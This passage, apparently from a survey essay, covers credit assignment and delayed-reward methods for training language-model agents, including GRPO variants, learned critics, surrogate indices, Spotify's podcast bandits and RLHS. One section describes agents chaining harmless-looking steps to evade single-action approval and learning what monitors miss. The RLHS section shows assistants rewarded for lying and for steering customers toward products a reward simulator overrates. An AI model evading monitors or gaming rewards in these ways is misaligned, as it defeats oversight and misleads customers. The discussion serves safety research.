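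*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids learned scores by having a program check each step. Each type of step has specified inputs and outputs, and the program tests whether the step complied with them. This requires no step labels, and there is no learned judge for the policy to exploit. But a check on the form of a result can miss a wrong answer, such as 4 × 3 = 14 when the step only has to return a whole number.

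Step scores seem most useful where no rule can check the result, but their reliability is also harder to establish there. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), most work on process reward models has focused on formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is right. *PRO-Step* applies them to answering questions with retrieved documents, where a step must both follow logically and have support in the retrieved passages. Its reward model writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. *BioPRM* trains a model to judge each step of a biological protocol. Properly testing a protocol requires an experiment, so catching a bad step beforehand could save a long wait.

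Theorists have also asked whether process supervision has a fundamental advantage. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) cites the success of automatic labels and of training on outcomes alone as a sign that its statistical benefits may be smaller than researchers had assumed. Even if this is right, the claim concerns how much data a learner needs to do well by the final score, so it does not address the safety argument, which is about cases where that score is late or wrong.

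Longer tasks strengthen the case for finer feedback. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) calls giving every token the same advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter answers but becomes less informative over the many turns of an agent's task. Zhang does not rank the methods, because their published results are too different to compare. Zhang also treats the scores of process reward models as proxies unless someone has checked them against what happens when the agent continues from the scored step or takes a different one.

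*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and finds that researchers are turning to step-level signals both to train agents and to evaluate them. If the training and evaluation signals rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, an agent can learn the mistake and then get a good evaluation for it.

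## 2024 onward: finding the decisive turn in a long agent task

A language model that repairs a large program reads files, edits code and runs tests, often many times over. One response from the model, together with what the computer sends back, makes up a turn. A repair can take dozens of turns, and often the only score comes at the end, when the program passes its tests or fails them. Zhang, whose survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, gives these typical sizes:

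| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household tasks and shopping in simple simulations (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

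Most turns are routine, but a few, such as choosing which file to search for the bug, can settle the outcome. Zhang calls these turns bifurcation points and notes that they can often be recognized only afterwards. Process reward models, which score the steps of a written solution, are harder to apply to agent tasks because nobody can tell whether a search query was useful until the results come back.

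### GRPO: the same credit for every turn

Most of the newer methods build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose a model attempts a repair eight times and succeeds twice. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, whether it helped or not. One of the successful attempts may have wasted turns 5 to 11 on the same useless search before finding the bug at turn 12. Training reinforces the useless search as strongly as the discovery. A failed attempt may also have found the bug but then spoiled the repair with a bad last edit. In that case, training discourages the discovery.

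Over enough attempts, the useless search will also appear in failed attempts, and its credit will fall. But attempts at long tasks take a lot of compute, and many groups contain no success. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in about two-thirds of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

Zhang's survey describes the "echo trap", a failure named in the work on RAGEN, a training framework for agents. Agents trained with GRPO converged on repetitive behaviour, such as repeatedly calling the same tool with the same parameters. Zhang attributes this to updates too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. At one point, Zhang says the signal-to-noise ratio per action over 100 turns is roughly a hundredth of its value for a single turn. Elsewhere, Zhang takes the more defensible position that no such multiplier applies universally, because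 the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the updates for different actions are correlated.

### Starting again from the middle

The most direct way to find out whether turn 12 mattered is to rerun the task from just before it and from just after it. If two of eight attempts from before the turn succeed, and six of eight from after it, the turn raised the chance of success by about 0.5.

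VinePPO, a method from 2025, estimates the value of a point in a written solution by averaging the rewards of several fresh continuations from it, instead of using PPO's learned value function. According to Zhang, it improved on PPO baselines on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. A model can resume a written solution by reading the text so far, but resuming a software repair also means restoring files, browser sessions and any programs that were running, which can take from seconds to minutes. Analysing one attempt at a 60-turn task with eight new attempts from every turn would require 480 partial attempts, equivalent to about 240 complete ones if they average half the length.

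In a small simulation, restoration can be exact. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks by typing commands. The researchers chose 64 decisions, sampled eight new responses at each and continued twice from every response. All 1,024 branches passed checks that the observations, available actions, model input and a digital fingerprint of the environment matched the original. The researchers used these branches to study an agent they had already trained, so the test doesn't show that restoration improves training.

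Zhang's first identification result explains why restoration is worth the trouble. Let $a$ be the action that the agent took and $a'$ an alternative drawn from a stated distribution. The effect of the action is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same state, same rules afterwards}\big],$$

where the rules cover the policy that continues the task, the time limit and the scoring. If an evaluator restores the exact state before each action and applies the same rules to both branches, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. The estimate can still be noisy, but more branches will reduce the noise.

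The result also shows that an action has no single correct credit. Suppose that reading the error log leads to success 70% of the time, asking the user 60%, and guessing 10%. Reading the log then has a credit of 0.1 relative to asking and 0.6 relative to guessing. The credit would also change with a more skilful agent, which might recover from a bad guess.

The exact state is hard to restore. Giving a model the same text again may not reproduce its internal state exactly, and even loading a saved internal state doesn't restore the files the agent has changed. Zhang recommends repeating branches that should be identical and measuring how much they differ. If they differ by 0.1 on average, an estimated credit of 0.05 could easily be noise.

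### Turns that start from the same observation

Several attempts at one task sometimes reach the same situation even though nobody resets the environment to it. GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, groups the turns at which the agent saw exactly the same observation and compares the discounted returns that followed.

GiGPO computes an advantage for each step by comparing attempts that reach the same state, and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole attempt. This requires no extra attempts and no critic. For example, suppose that three of eight attempts at a household task reach the same closed fridge. In one, the agent opens it and finishes the task four steps later, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the return is $0.95^4$, or 0.81. In the other two, the agent walks away and never finishes, so the return is 0. The average return is 0.27, so opening the fridge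 gets a positive advantage and walking away gets a negative one.

GiGPO's developers tested it on ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps per task, and on WebShop, a simulated shop, with a limit of 15. They trained two small versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, the smaller model succeeded in 86.7% of tasks after training with GiGPO, compared with 72.8% after GRPO. The larger model reached 90.8%, compared with 77.6%. On WebShop, GiGPO beat GRPO by 10.6 percentage points with the smaller model and 9.1 with the larger.

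Agents with the same observation can be in different states. One agent in front of the closed fridge may be holding the egg it needs, while another is still looking for it. A successor, HGPO, therefore compares turns whose recent histories also match. With updated training software and two earlier interactions visible to the agent, HGPO brought the smaller model to 92.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 90.2% for GiGPO. Letting the agent see four earlier interactions instead of two raised GiGPO to 93.3%, a slightly larger gain than the switch to HGPO. Chen and colleagues list as an open question how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the software around it. The question matters for judging credit assignment because changes to that software can affect scores as much as changes to the credit assignment method.

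### Mixing episode credit and step credit

Episode credit reflects the real outcome but spreads it over every turn. Step credit is more specific but comes from small groups of turns that may not be comparable. Granularity-adaptive credit assignment (GACA), the method in the paper with the 1,024 branches, balances the two separately for each turn.

GACA relies more on step credit when the model's response was surprising by its own standards. After an attempt, it takes the average of $-\log(\text{probability})$ over the tokens of each response, and divides by the average over all responses in that attempt. This gives a score $c_t$ that is above 1 for the more surprising turns. With $A^E$ for the episode advantage and $A^S_t$ for the step advantage, the mixture is

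$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^E + \lambda_t\,A^S_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1)$$

A successful attempt with an episode advantage of 1.73 might contain a turn with a step advantage of −0.5. If the response was routine, with $c_t = 0.4$, the step advantage gets a weight of 0.6 and the turn's overall advantage is 0.39. If the response was surprising, with $c_t = 1.6$, the weight is 0.9 and the overall advantage is −0.28, so training discourages the turn even though the attempt succeeded. The calculation reuses probabilities the system has already computed and adds about 0.09 seconds to a training iteration of 372 seconds.

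These are the success rates in per cent that GACA's developers compare, with HGPO in an earlier version that used the same limit of 15 steps on WebShop:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HGPO | 92.5 | 94.8 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

The comparison favours GACA because its developers trained the smaller ALFWorld model for 300 updates and reported the best checkpoint, update 275, while the other methods had 150 or 160 updates. At update 150, GACA's success rate was 92.2%, between GiGPO's 90.2% and HGPO's 92.8% with the updated software and the same two interactions of history.

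Tests within the study are more informative because they followed one protocol. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, the success rate was 85.9% with episode credit alone and 84.6% with step credit alone. Mixing the two equally at every turn raised success to 93.1%, and the adaptive mixture raised it to 96.9%. When the researchers shuffled the surprise scores among the turns of each attempt, success fell to 88.5%, which suggests that it matters which turns get more step credit.

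The evidence for the adaptive part is still thin. Its lead over the equal mixture is about five of the 128 test tasks. The reported error margins on ALFWorld come from testing one trained model three times, so they leave out the variation between training runs. Repeated tests of the same checkpoint also varied a good deal, with scores of 89.1%, 89.8% and 97.7% at update 150.

A surprising response may also be unimportant. In a separate check on 32 tasks, two fresh responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising of two turns and 10.4% at the less surprising one. On average, then, surprise does indicate that the agent could have acted differently. But a different action might not have changed the outcome, since an agent may hesitate between two equally good routes to the kitchen.

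### Critics that learn the value of a turn

A learned critic can judge situations that never recur exactly. ArCHer, from early 2024, gave an agent two levels of learning. A critic estimates the value of each complete response from a store of past attempts, and the language model learns which tokens to write from the critic's estimates. AgentPRM trains its critic by temporal-difference learning and combines the errors of later turns into an advantage,

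$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error at turn $t$ and $\lambda$ has the same role as in eligibility traces. This avoids restarting the environment. In tests on tool use, coding and web navigation, Zhang reports, AgentPRM was eight times as sample-efficient as training a process reward model on repeated continuations.

SWEET-RL, developed at Meta, gives the critic information that the agent does not have in training or deployment, such as the correct answer and the rest of the attempt. This helps the critic identify a useful question to the user before the conversation has visibly improved. But any critic can be wrong, and the bootstrapping that reduces the number of attempts needed also passes the critic's errors from later turns to earlier ones.

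### Asking the model to look back

Once an attempt is over, a language model can read the record and judge which turns mattered. HCAPO does this by generating alternatives to each turn after seeing the complete attempt. The idea comes from hindsight credit assignment, which estimated how likely an action was given what followed. But the alternatives are only written, not tried, and knowing that an attempt succeeded does not show whether a particular turn caused the success or was lucky.

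*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's opinion against other attempts at the same task. Its agents search for documents to answer difficult questions. When the record of an attempt becomes too long, the agent writes a summary to continue from and cites the earlier turns that contained the most important evidence. A model rewarded for its own citations could cite every turn, so the method compares citations across attempts. It treats two searches as the same turn if they returned largely the same documents.

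In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets extra credit. It gets even more if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cited a matching turn. It gets no extra credit if a failed attempt also cited a matching turn. In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets a larger penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cited a matching turn. For example, suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73. Uncited turns keep that advantage, a multiplier of 1.5 for an ordinary citation raises it to 2.60, and a multiplier of 2 for a repeated citation raises it to 3.46.

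Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on 747 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a search test with a fixed collection of documents. Training raised accuracy by 37.0 points for the smaller model and 36.2 for the larger one. The baselines were GRPO, GiGPO and two methods that shorten the record during training, one of which also assigns credit to selected turns. *Self-Credit* beat the strongest baseline by 8.5 points with the smaller model and 5.6 with the larger. It also led by 4.9 and 4.7 points on two tests of research on the open web.

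The evaluation used only 83 BrowseComp-Plus questions, so the leads over the best baseline are about seven and five questions. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 points from the choice of questions alone, although smaller differences can be reliable when methods are tested on the same questions. The method also assumes that turns contribute independently to the outcome. This assumption fails when one search only makes sense after another, and Minsky doubted in 1961 that any strong problem solver would satisfy it.

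### What a text log can hide

Zhang's second identification result concerns records of this kind. If a log omits something that affected both the agent's choice and the outcome, even a perfect reader may be unable to tell whether the action helped or did harm. Zhang's proof is abstract, but a cleaning robot can illustrate it. Half the floors in a building are tile and half are wood. The robot uses a wet mop on tile and a dry mop on wood, every floor comes out clean, and the log records the mop and the result but not the floor. Two different worlds would produce this log:

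| | Wet mop on tile | Wet mop on wood | Dry mop on tile | Dry mop on wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Clean | Clean | Streaky | Clean |
| World 2 | Clean | Streaky | Clean | Clean |

In world 1, always using the wet mop would clean every floor, while always using the dry mop would clean only half of them, so the wet mop's credit is +0.5. In world 2, its credit is −0.5. The log is identical in both worlds, so we could not tell which credit is correct by collecting more of it. We could find out by restoring the scene and trying the other mop.

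Logs can be enough to estimate an action's effect on the outcome if two conditions hold. Among attempts with the same recorded state, the agent's choice must be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, and each action under comparison must sometimes occur. A language model's choice depends on its input and a random draw, so a log of its complete input should come close to meeting the first condition. But two attempts rarely have the same complete input after the first few turns. Methods that match turns by their latest observation, or by the documents that a search returned, ignore the rest of the history, so they may not meet the first condition.

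Zhang's caution about unchecked process reward scores therefore also applies to scores from critics and language-model judges. These scores may still improve training, but Zhang objects to calling them an action's causal contribution until someone has checked them against restored branches.

Many of the surveyed experiments also lack adequate controls. Zhang audited 42 of the papers, and nearly all compared their method with one that gives credit to whole attempts, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget. Ten repeated the training to measure how much results vary, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. Most tests had between 5 and 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more.

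### Less information per unit of computing

How much can a model learn from one success or failure at the end of a long task? The philosopher Toby Ord takes up this question in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If the chance of success is $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. At 25%, as in the example of eight attempts, it is 0.81 bits, and at 1% only 0.08, because failure was almost certain anyway.

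Ord compares this with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text and gets a correction at every token:

| Training | Tokens per correction or score | Approximate upper limit, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, at the start | 1 | 16 |
| Pre-training, for most of its length | 1 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on long reasoning | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

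The last row depends on Ord's guess that o3 wrote about a million tokens on the hardest tasks it could complete half the time. On these figures, reinforcement learning gets around a millionth as much information from a unit of computing as pre-training does, and that fraction shrinks as tasks get longer.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. He also notes that scores for partial success can carry more than 1 bit, and that some information is more useful than other information. Whether a repair worked is nearly always relevant to learning repairs, but the exact wording of a hasty website comment is seldom useful. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose fivefold, although all its marks for right and wrong answers together contained at most about 660 kilobytes of information.

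Ord explains such successes by arguing that reinforcement learning can teach a narrow skill in great depth but adds little breadth. He expects it to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared when developers scaled up pre-training. The information limits alone do not establish this hypothesis.

Credit assignment that only redistributes the same final scores adds no new information, but it can help the model use more of what those scores contain. Branching from a partly completed attempt does add new scores. Restarting a 60-turn task at turn 55, for example, yields another result for about a twelfth of the tokens of a full attempt. Zhang asks whether a fixed budget is better spent on many attempts with crude credit or fewer with precise credit, and finds no paper that answers this systematically. Zhang guesses that precise credit becomes worthwhile as tasks get longer.

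Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, also estimated from OpenAI's benchmark results that letting a model use 100 times as much computing when it answers gave about the same gain as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A reply from the research organization Epoch AI, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, agrees that more computing at answer time often looks more efficient for tasks that a model can already solve that way. But it adds that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, that this training has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, and that it also lets models do new tasks.

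The information argument does not fully explain Ord's estimate either. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training, a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift sideways but keep its slope. The slope flattens only if the inefficiency grows during training. Attempts that get longer as training proceeds would make it grow, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

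### Tasks that nobody can run twice

GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, and branching needs a way to return to an earlier state. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls this repeatability "grindability" and argues that it matters as much as a reliable check of the result. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout.

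Patel thinks this partly explains why AI systems have progressed more slowly at operating ordinary software than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether, for example, an order went through. He mentions other causes, including less training data of the right kind. Developers can build copies of common websites and applications for AI systems to practise on, and he expects rapid progress once the systems can build the copies themselves.

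No such copy exists for founding a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take months or years, and the developer cannot repeat the campaign with one speech changed. The developer therefore cannot collect a group of eight attempts, so GRPO has no average to compare each attempt with, and other methods cannot match turns across the group. A critic or a language model can still judge a single attempt, but the developer has no branches to check that judgement against.

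AI companies hope that an agent trained on enough repeatable tasks will also learn to handle tasks that can't be repeated. Patel regards this as an open question. As evidence against the hope, he cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse on inputs longer than those they trained on. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and it is weak evidence about whether skills transfer from software to politics.

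### Judging a whole sequence of actions

Looking for the decisive turn can also mislead an overseer, because some harmful plans don't have one. Suppose an agent reads a customer list, compresses it and later sends a file to an outside address. Each action could be part of ordinary work, and a reviewer who saw them separately might approve all three.

Many safety controls block or approve single actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when agents work for hours, days or weeks, a series of acceptable-looking steps can still lead to an outcome nobody would have approved, and a persistent model can learn what an approval system misses. It concludes that an overseer also has to consider what the whole sequence of actions is working towards.

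A person can hardly do this for every task. In one set of SWE-bench runs, agents used about 131,000 tokens each on average. If most of that is prose, it is roughly 100,000 words and would take more than six hours to read. OpenAI built an automatic monitor that reviews the record of the whole attempt as it grows. If the monitor detects signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, it can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

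To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. The company was testing its own system and published no rates for this comparison. It notes that the replays did not perfectly reproduce the original conditions and that the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some of the improvement may have come from differences between the runs.

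## 2025 onward: rewarding consequences that were awaited, predicted or simulated

Even a reviewer who reads the whole record of an agent's work may not know its consequences. A customer can end a chat with a shopping assistant satisfied and discover a week later that her new television lacks the one feature she asked for. If the developer trains the assistant on the rating she gave right after the chat, training rewards whatever pleased her then. Her opinion a week later would be a better guide, but other outcomes take years to appear, and an assistant that had to wait for them would learn nothing in the meantime.

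Developers can shorten the wait for an outcome by predicting it from early signs, training on past cases whose outcomes they know, or simulating what would probably happen next.

### The surrogate index

Economists have the same problem when a government must decide on smaller school classes before anyone knows whether they help pupils graduate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data to estimate such effects early. (An earlier version of their paper dates from 2019.) One set comes from an experiment that puts some pupils in small classes and records their test scores soon afterwards. The other contains older records of test scores and graduation for different pupils, with no information on class size. From the older records, the researchers estimate the surrogate index,

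$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s,\, X = x],$$

which is the expected long-term outcome $Y$ for a person with short-term results $s$ and background characteristics $x$. If the experiment assigned its treatment at random, the estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the two groups,

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W = 1] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W = 0],$$

where $W$ is 1 for people who got the treatment and 0 for the others.

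Suppose small classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. The index then predicts that small classes raise graduation by $4 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.3 = 2.6$ percentage points.

The central assumption, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term results. Among people with the same $S$ and $X$, knowing who got the treatment must not help predict $Y$. The link between scores and graduation must also be the same in both data sets. Class size may violate surrogacy because, as Athey and colleagues note, smaller classes may affect earnings through non-cognitive skills that tests do not fully measure. If small classes also make pupils more persistent, and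 this adds another 2 points to the graduation rate, the true effect is 4.6 points and the index misses almost half of it. We cannot detect the error from these two data sets because neither contains both class size and graduation.

In reinforcement learning terms, the surrogate index is a value function, and surrogacy corresponds to the Markov property. Like bootstrapping, using the index in place of the final outcome reduces noise but can introduce bias.

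Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results from four sites. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and built the index from data on the other three sites. With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. Getting the same precision from the nine-year outcomes would have required about 2.4 times as many participants. They propose a library of short-term measures that have matched long-term results in several studies. That seems sensible, since a match in one job-training programme is weak evidence that the same measures would work for a school reform.

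### When early signs point the wrong way

Online platforms test thousands of changes a year and rarely wait more than a few weeks for results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities compared their experience. Most thought that an effect seldom changes sign between the short and the long run. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. The participants also found that the short-run value of the metric they cared about was often hard to improve on as a predictor of its long-run value.

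The exceptions matter more for training an agent. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer checks on quality. After a month, they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A learner trained on the first month's activity would have removed the checks.

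Most product changes are not designed to exploit the early metric, so the Netflix figure probably overstates how well early signs would work as a reward. In training, the highest scores may go to actions whose early and late effects differ, as when the robot pours bleach down the drain.

An early sign can also predict the outcome without causing it. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, people with more free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to stay for months. If a platform adds automatic playback, people may listen more this week without having more free time, so an index based on past listening will overestimate how many of them will stay. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, several methods that relied on observed behaviour gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. *The Proximal Surrogate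 Index* (2026) develops a version of the index for cases with such hidden common causes.

The workshop participants preferred to learn the link between early and late effects from past experiments, where random assignment removes this problem. But this approach needs many long experiments, which few platforms have.

Even so, early data can be much more useful for predicting the long-term outcome than for replacing it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the two uses at a business trying to keep its customers. After the first month, effects estimated with a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the actual effects on revenue over 18 months. Policies that directly maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform what the business was already doing.

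### Podcasts that people keep listening to

Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. For a new show, that means waiting 60 days for the first complete result. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the result arrives gradually, which they called progressive feedback. After ten days, for example, Spotify already knows on which of those days each listener came back.

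Their model starts from older shows with complete 60-day records and learns how activity on each day goes together with activity on later days. It treats these quantities as normally distributed, which gives a simple rule for updating a prediction. Let $\bar{s}$ be the average number of active days in a new show's first ten days, among $m$ listeners, and $R$ the show's average over 60 days. The prediction is

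$$\hat{R} = \mu_R + \frac{\text{Cov}(R,S)}{\text{Var}(S) + V/m}\,(\bar{s} - \mu_S),$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the averages for older shows, $\text{Var}(S)$ and $\text{Cov}(R,S)$ describe how shows differ from one another, and $V$ is the variance between listeners of the same show.

Suppose older shows average 3 active days over 60 days and 1.5 over the first ten. The covariance is 0.12, and the variances are 0.04 between shows and 2 between listeners. A new show averages 1.9 active days in its first ten. With thousands of listeners, $V/m$ is negligible and the predicted 60-day average is $3 + 3 \times 0.4 = 4.2$ days. With only 50 listeners, $V/m$ is 0.04 and the prediction falls to 3.6 days, because half of the difference could be luck.

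The learner also tracks the uncertainty of each prediction. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each show from the range of plausible ones and recommends the show with the highest draw, so promising but uncertain shows still get some recommendations. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the study, proves a bound on the learner's regret. Progressive feedback multiplies this bound by roughly $e^{-v}$, where $v$ measures how much the early signals reveal about the rewards still to come. If they reveal nothing, $v$ is 0 and the bound doesn't change. At $v = 1$, it falls to about 37% of its value without the feedback.

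Zhang and colleagues then ran simulations with the records of 200 real shows. They compared the progressive-feedback method with a learner that waited for the full 60 days and with one that used a common proxy, whether the listener came back on the day after discovering the show. The learner that used this proxy was the only one whose regret showed no sign of levelling off. The learner that waited did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. The progressive-feedback method did only slightly worse than a hypothetical learner that saw all 60 days immediately. Most of its advantage came from what it had learned from older shows, without which it did no better than waiting.

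Spotify also tested the prediction model in its app for two months, with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group got recommendations from an earlier model that predicted long-term listening but could learn only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days before. These are the changes relative to that group, per recommendation that appeared on a user's screen:

| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows |
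|---|---|---|
| Users who tried the show | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Active days over 60 days | More than +50% | +7% |
| Minutes over 60 days | More than +50% | More than +10% |

This is strong evidence that predicting a delayed outcome can work in practice, and Spotify has since adopted the method for podcast recommendations. The evidence doesn't cover the whole algorithm, though, because the version in the app did no deliberate exploration. The problem is also unusually favourable because thousands of listeners try the same show, each outcome arrives on a fixed schedule, and the model treats each recommendation as a separate decision. Zhang and colleagues leave tasks with many connected decisions to future work.

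*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) found that its neural network did as well as an ordinary learner that waited for the outcome, even when the early signals carried no information about that outcome. The network outperformed that learner when the signals were informative and the items to predict arrived in the most difficult order.

### Questions whose answers are already known

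A forecast made in January about whether a bill will pass by June takes five months to score. But in July, a developer can put the same question to a language model whose training text ends the previous December. The developer can score the answer immediately, because the outcome is already known and the training text doesn't include it. Turtel and colleagues used outcomes this way to train language-model forecasters in 2025.

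A suitable reward is the negative of the Brier score, $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the model's probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true chance is $q$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

so the model does best by stating the true chance. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30. An overseer's impression of the forecast does not enter into the score, so the model gains nothing by sounding convincing. A single answer says little about any one forecast, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time, but a large collection of past questions averages out this luck.

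The main danger is that the model already has access to the answer. Its training text may include articles from after the question's date, or a search tool may return a page updated after that date. The question itself may also be a clue, since probably nobody would have written a question about whether an obscure minister will resign in March unless he did.

Suppose a test has 500 questions about events that each had an even chance of happening. The best honest forecast is 50% on every question, which gives an average score of 0.25. If the model has read the answers to 100 of them, its average falls to 0.20, and it looks better than any honest forecaster could be. Leaks do more damage in training because they reward the model for finding answers, which don't yet exist for questions about the future, instead of weighing evidence.

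Splitting the data by date removes much of the risk. Spotify's researchers fitted their model to shows from September to December 2021 and tested its predictions on shows from January to March 2022. This split still gives the model slightly more information than a live system would have had in January, because the 60-day record of a listener who discovered a show in late December was not complete until late February.

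Past outcomes also cover only the choices that people made. A record of a customer who bought a television and regretted it doesn't show how much she would have liked a different one. To train an adviser, the developer also needs outcomes for advice that nobody has yet followed.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates the outcomes of conversations. It modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training an assistant on people's preferences. In ordinary RLHF, a person judges a conversation as soon as it ends. If the conversation was about a purchase, the person has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that guess.

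Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what she does next, and let $s$ be the state of the world, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution. $U(s,z)$ is the benefit she can expect as a result. Liang and colleagues distinguish

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot|z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

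The foresight value uses the customer's belief $b$ about the world, which depends on what the assistant told her. The hindsight value uses the probabilities $P_W$ from a separate simulator that is not given the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and none of the shop's televisions have it. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the assistant is honest, she buys nothing and the value is 0. If it claims that a television has 8K and she is 90% sure this is true, she buys it, and the foresight value is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so feedback based on foresight rewards the lie. Now suppose the simulator gives the television a 10% chance of having 8K. The hindsight value of the same purchase is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, and nothing the assistant says can raise the simulator's estimate. Honesty now scores better, even though the simulator is slightly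 inaccurate.

This independence depends on keeping the conversation out of the simulator's input. If the input included the assistant's false claim and the simulator simulated outcomes as if it were true, training would again reward the lie.

It also removes only one of the assistant's incentives. The assistant can no longer gain by raising false hopes about a given purchase, but it still influences which purchase the customer makes. If the simulator wrongly gives one television a 60% chance of having 8K, selling that television has a hindsight value of 0.2, compared with 0 for honesty. Over many updates, the assistant could learn which products the simulator overrates and steer customers towards them, even though, as Liang and colleagues rightly say, it has no incentive to create those errors.

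Their theorem concerns a different source of error, the point at which the simulation stops. If rewards lie between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$ and the simulation covers $N$ steps, the estimated difference in value between two assistants is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, this limit is about 36 after 100 steps and 0.004 after 1,000. The result supports looking further ahead if what the evaluator sees is correct.

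### The shopping experiment

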